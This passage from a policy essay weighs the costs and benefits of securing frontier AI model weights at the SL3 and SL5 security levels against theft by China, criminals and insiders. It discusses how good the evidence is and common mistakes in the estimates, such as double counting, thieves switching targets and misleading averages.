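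With a 20 per cent slowdown, SL5 fails in the mixed case but still passes in the racing case. This fits Brundage's view, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, that protection from sophisticated state attackers is sometimes worth it. Brundage also argues that weights are a good thing to protect, but calls it reasonable to think that such protection would slow research too much to be worth it.

#### Whose loss counts

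A lab that bore a tenth of the harm wouldn't buy SL3, and wouldn't buy SL5 even if it were sure China was racing. SL3 is worth buying for the lab only if it bears at least 59 per cent of the harm. IFP's essay on SL5 gives an extreme example, in which a foreign state plants a back door in a model to exploit in wartime and the company's profits don't suffer at all in peacetime.

#### How soon others catch up

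The two rows about the American lead and the row about open models use the triangle calculation from the section on theft, in which halving a lead cuts the value of a stolen model to a quarter. Under that calculation, SL3 is worth its cost only if open models stay at least three months behind. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months. IFP estimates around eight, which would raise SL3's benefit to about $2 billion. The calculation suits a thief who wants a lasting advantage, but not one who wants to build a weapon.

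The lead over China has a much bigger effect on whether SL5 is worthwhile. If a crackdown on distillation extended the lead to 18 months, SL5 would be worthwhile even in the partner case. With a four-month lead, it would be worthwhile only in the racing case.

#### Researchers and agreements

The table uses an invented figure of $10 million a year for the value of each departing researcher. At that figure, SL3 stops being worth its cost once about 21 researchers leave. A lab that excluded all 400 Chinese citizens in the earlier example would lose $4 billion a year, nearly as much as SL5 costs, not counting the value of any work those people might do for a competitor. Most of this loss is avoidable because it comes from the rules on staff rather than from the measures that secure the weights.

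Suppose a deal with China that limited catastrophic risk would be worth $200 billion a year. SL5 would then be worth its cost in the partner case if it made the deal only 1.3 percentage points more likely, and would no longer be worth its cost in the mixed case if it made the deal 1.2 points less likely. Nobody can predict a negotiation that precisely, or knows whether SL5 would make a deal more or less likely. SL3 is much less likely to hurt the chances of a deal, because it hides so little.

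### Evidence and guesses

The estimates of prices and time lags have the best support. The $0.3 billion for SL3 is based on what banks spend, and the length of the American lead is based on published tests. Both could still be wrong by a factor of two.

The 3 per cent annual rate for criminals and insiders fits the record of about 15 company-years without a publicly confirmed theft. There would be a 63 per cent chance of such a record at that rate, but still more than a 20 per cent chance if the rate were 10 per cent. The shares of risk removed are guesses based on RAND's security levels, which are untested.

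The chance of Chinese theft matters most for SL5 and has some of the weakest evidence. Dean reports a strong consensus among security professionals at workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. A 20 per cent yearly chance, which comes to 67 per cent over five years, would fit that. But the question covered every state, not just China, and people who attend AI security workshops may worry about theft more than most. Dean also assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the staff with access to a leading lab's secrets were working for the other side, roughly the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project. That rate dates from the 1940s, but using it is reasonable when there is nothing better.

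Terrorism analysts have more data for estimating the chance of an attack. In 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541. Mueller and Stewart calculated from this that insurers put the chance of an attack on the property below one in 30,000 a year. No insurer seems to have published a comparable price for insuring frontier weights against theft.

The losses are guesses too. The $100 billion for a Chinese theft is half of Mueller and Stewart's estimate of the losses from the September 11 attacks. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help China win a war would choose a far larger number.

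### Mistakes the method invites

Double counting is the easiest mistake. An engineer whom Chinese intelligence has bribed is both an insider and a Chinese attacker, but should be counted only once. Likewise, if a lab has already paid for shielded buildings as preparation, the $5 billion for SL5 shouldn't include them again.

A lab may also count a theft as prevented when the thief has only moved to another target. Farrow and Szanton add this diversion to the Gordon–Loeb model. If 41 per cent of the thieves whom SL3 stops rob an equally good lab instead, the benefit to society falls below SL3's cost. A rule that covers every frontier lab would prevent most of this diversion between labs. Thieves can also switch targets within a lab. If China took algorithmic insights whenever it couldn't get the weights, and the insights were worth a quarter as much, the chance of Chinese theft would have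 to be 6.9 per cent for SL5 to break even.

Worst-case thinking produces the opposite error. Mueller and Stewart criticise officials who imagine a disaster and then act as if it were certain. The sum should include the $5 trillion loss from the disaster above, multiplied by the small chance that a theft would cause it. A made-up small chance can still justify almost any budget, so the comparison should give the total with and without the disaster.

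Multiplying averages can also mislead. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that formulas of this kind can be a poor guide to where to spend on defence. One problem is that China would try hardest when a model was most valuable. Suppose that in half of all years the chance of theft is 5 per cent and the loss $20 billion, and in the other half they are 35 per cent and $180 billion. The averages are still 20 per cent and $100 billion, and multiplying them gives an expected loss of $20 billion a year, when the true figure is $32 billion.

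Attacks also come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new software flaw, and a fixed yearly chance doesn't capture this. In one simulation by Callegaro and colleagues, each attack directly sets off 0.6 more on average, and they find that a defender does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive. Their model is about organisations that face many attacks, so it may not describe a rare theft by a spy service. If it does, a lab that waits for the first attack before switching SL5 on could go through the whole burst without SL5's protection.

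The hardest mistake to avoid is treating China's intentions as fixed when the security might change them. Suppose China starts as a partner, but the secrecy of an SL5 site alarms Beijing and moves it into the mixed case. The table then shows a net benefit of $2.24 billion for SL5. But without SL5, the yearly chance of Chinese theft would have been 2 per cent and the expected loss $2 billion. With SL5, the chance is 8 per cent, of which a fifth gets through, so the expected loss is $1.6 billion. The lab has spent $5 billion to save $0.4 billion from China and $0.84 billion from everyone else, which leaves it $3.76 billion worse off. SL5 could also reduce attempts at theft, since agencies that expect to fail may stop trying.
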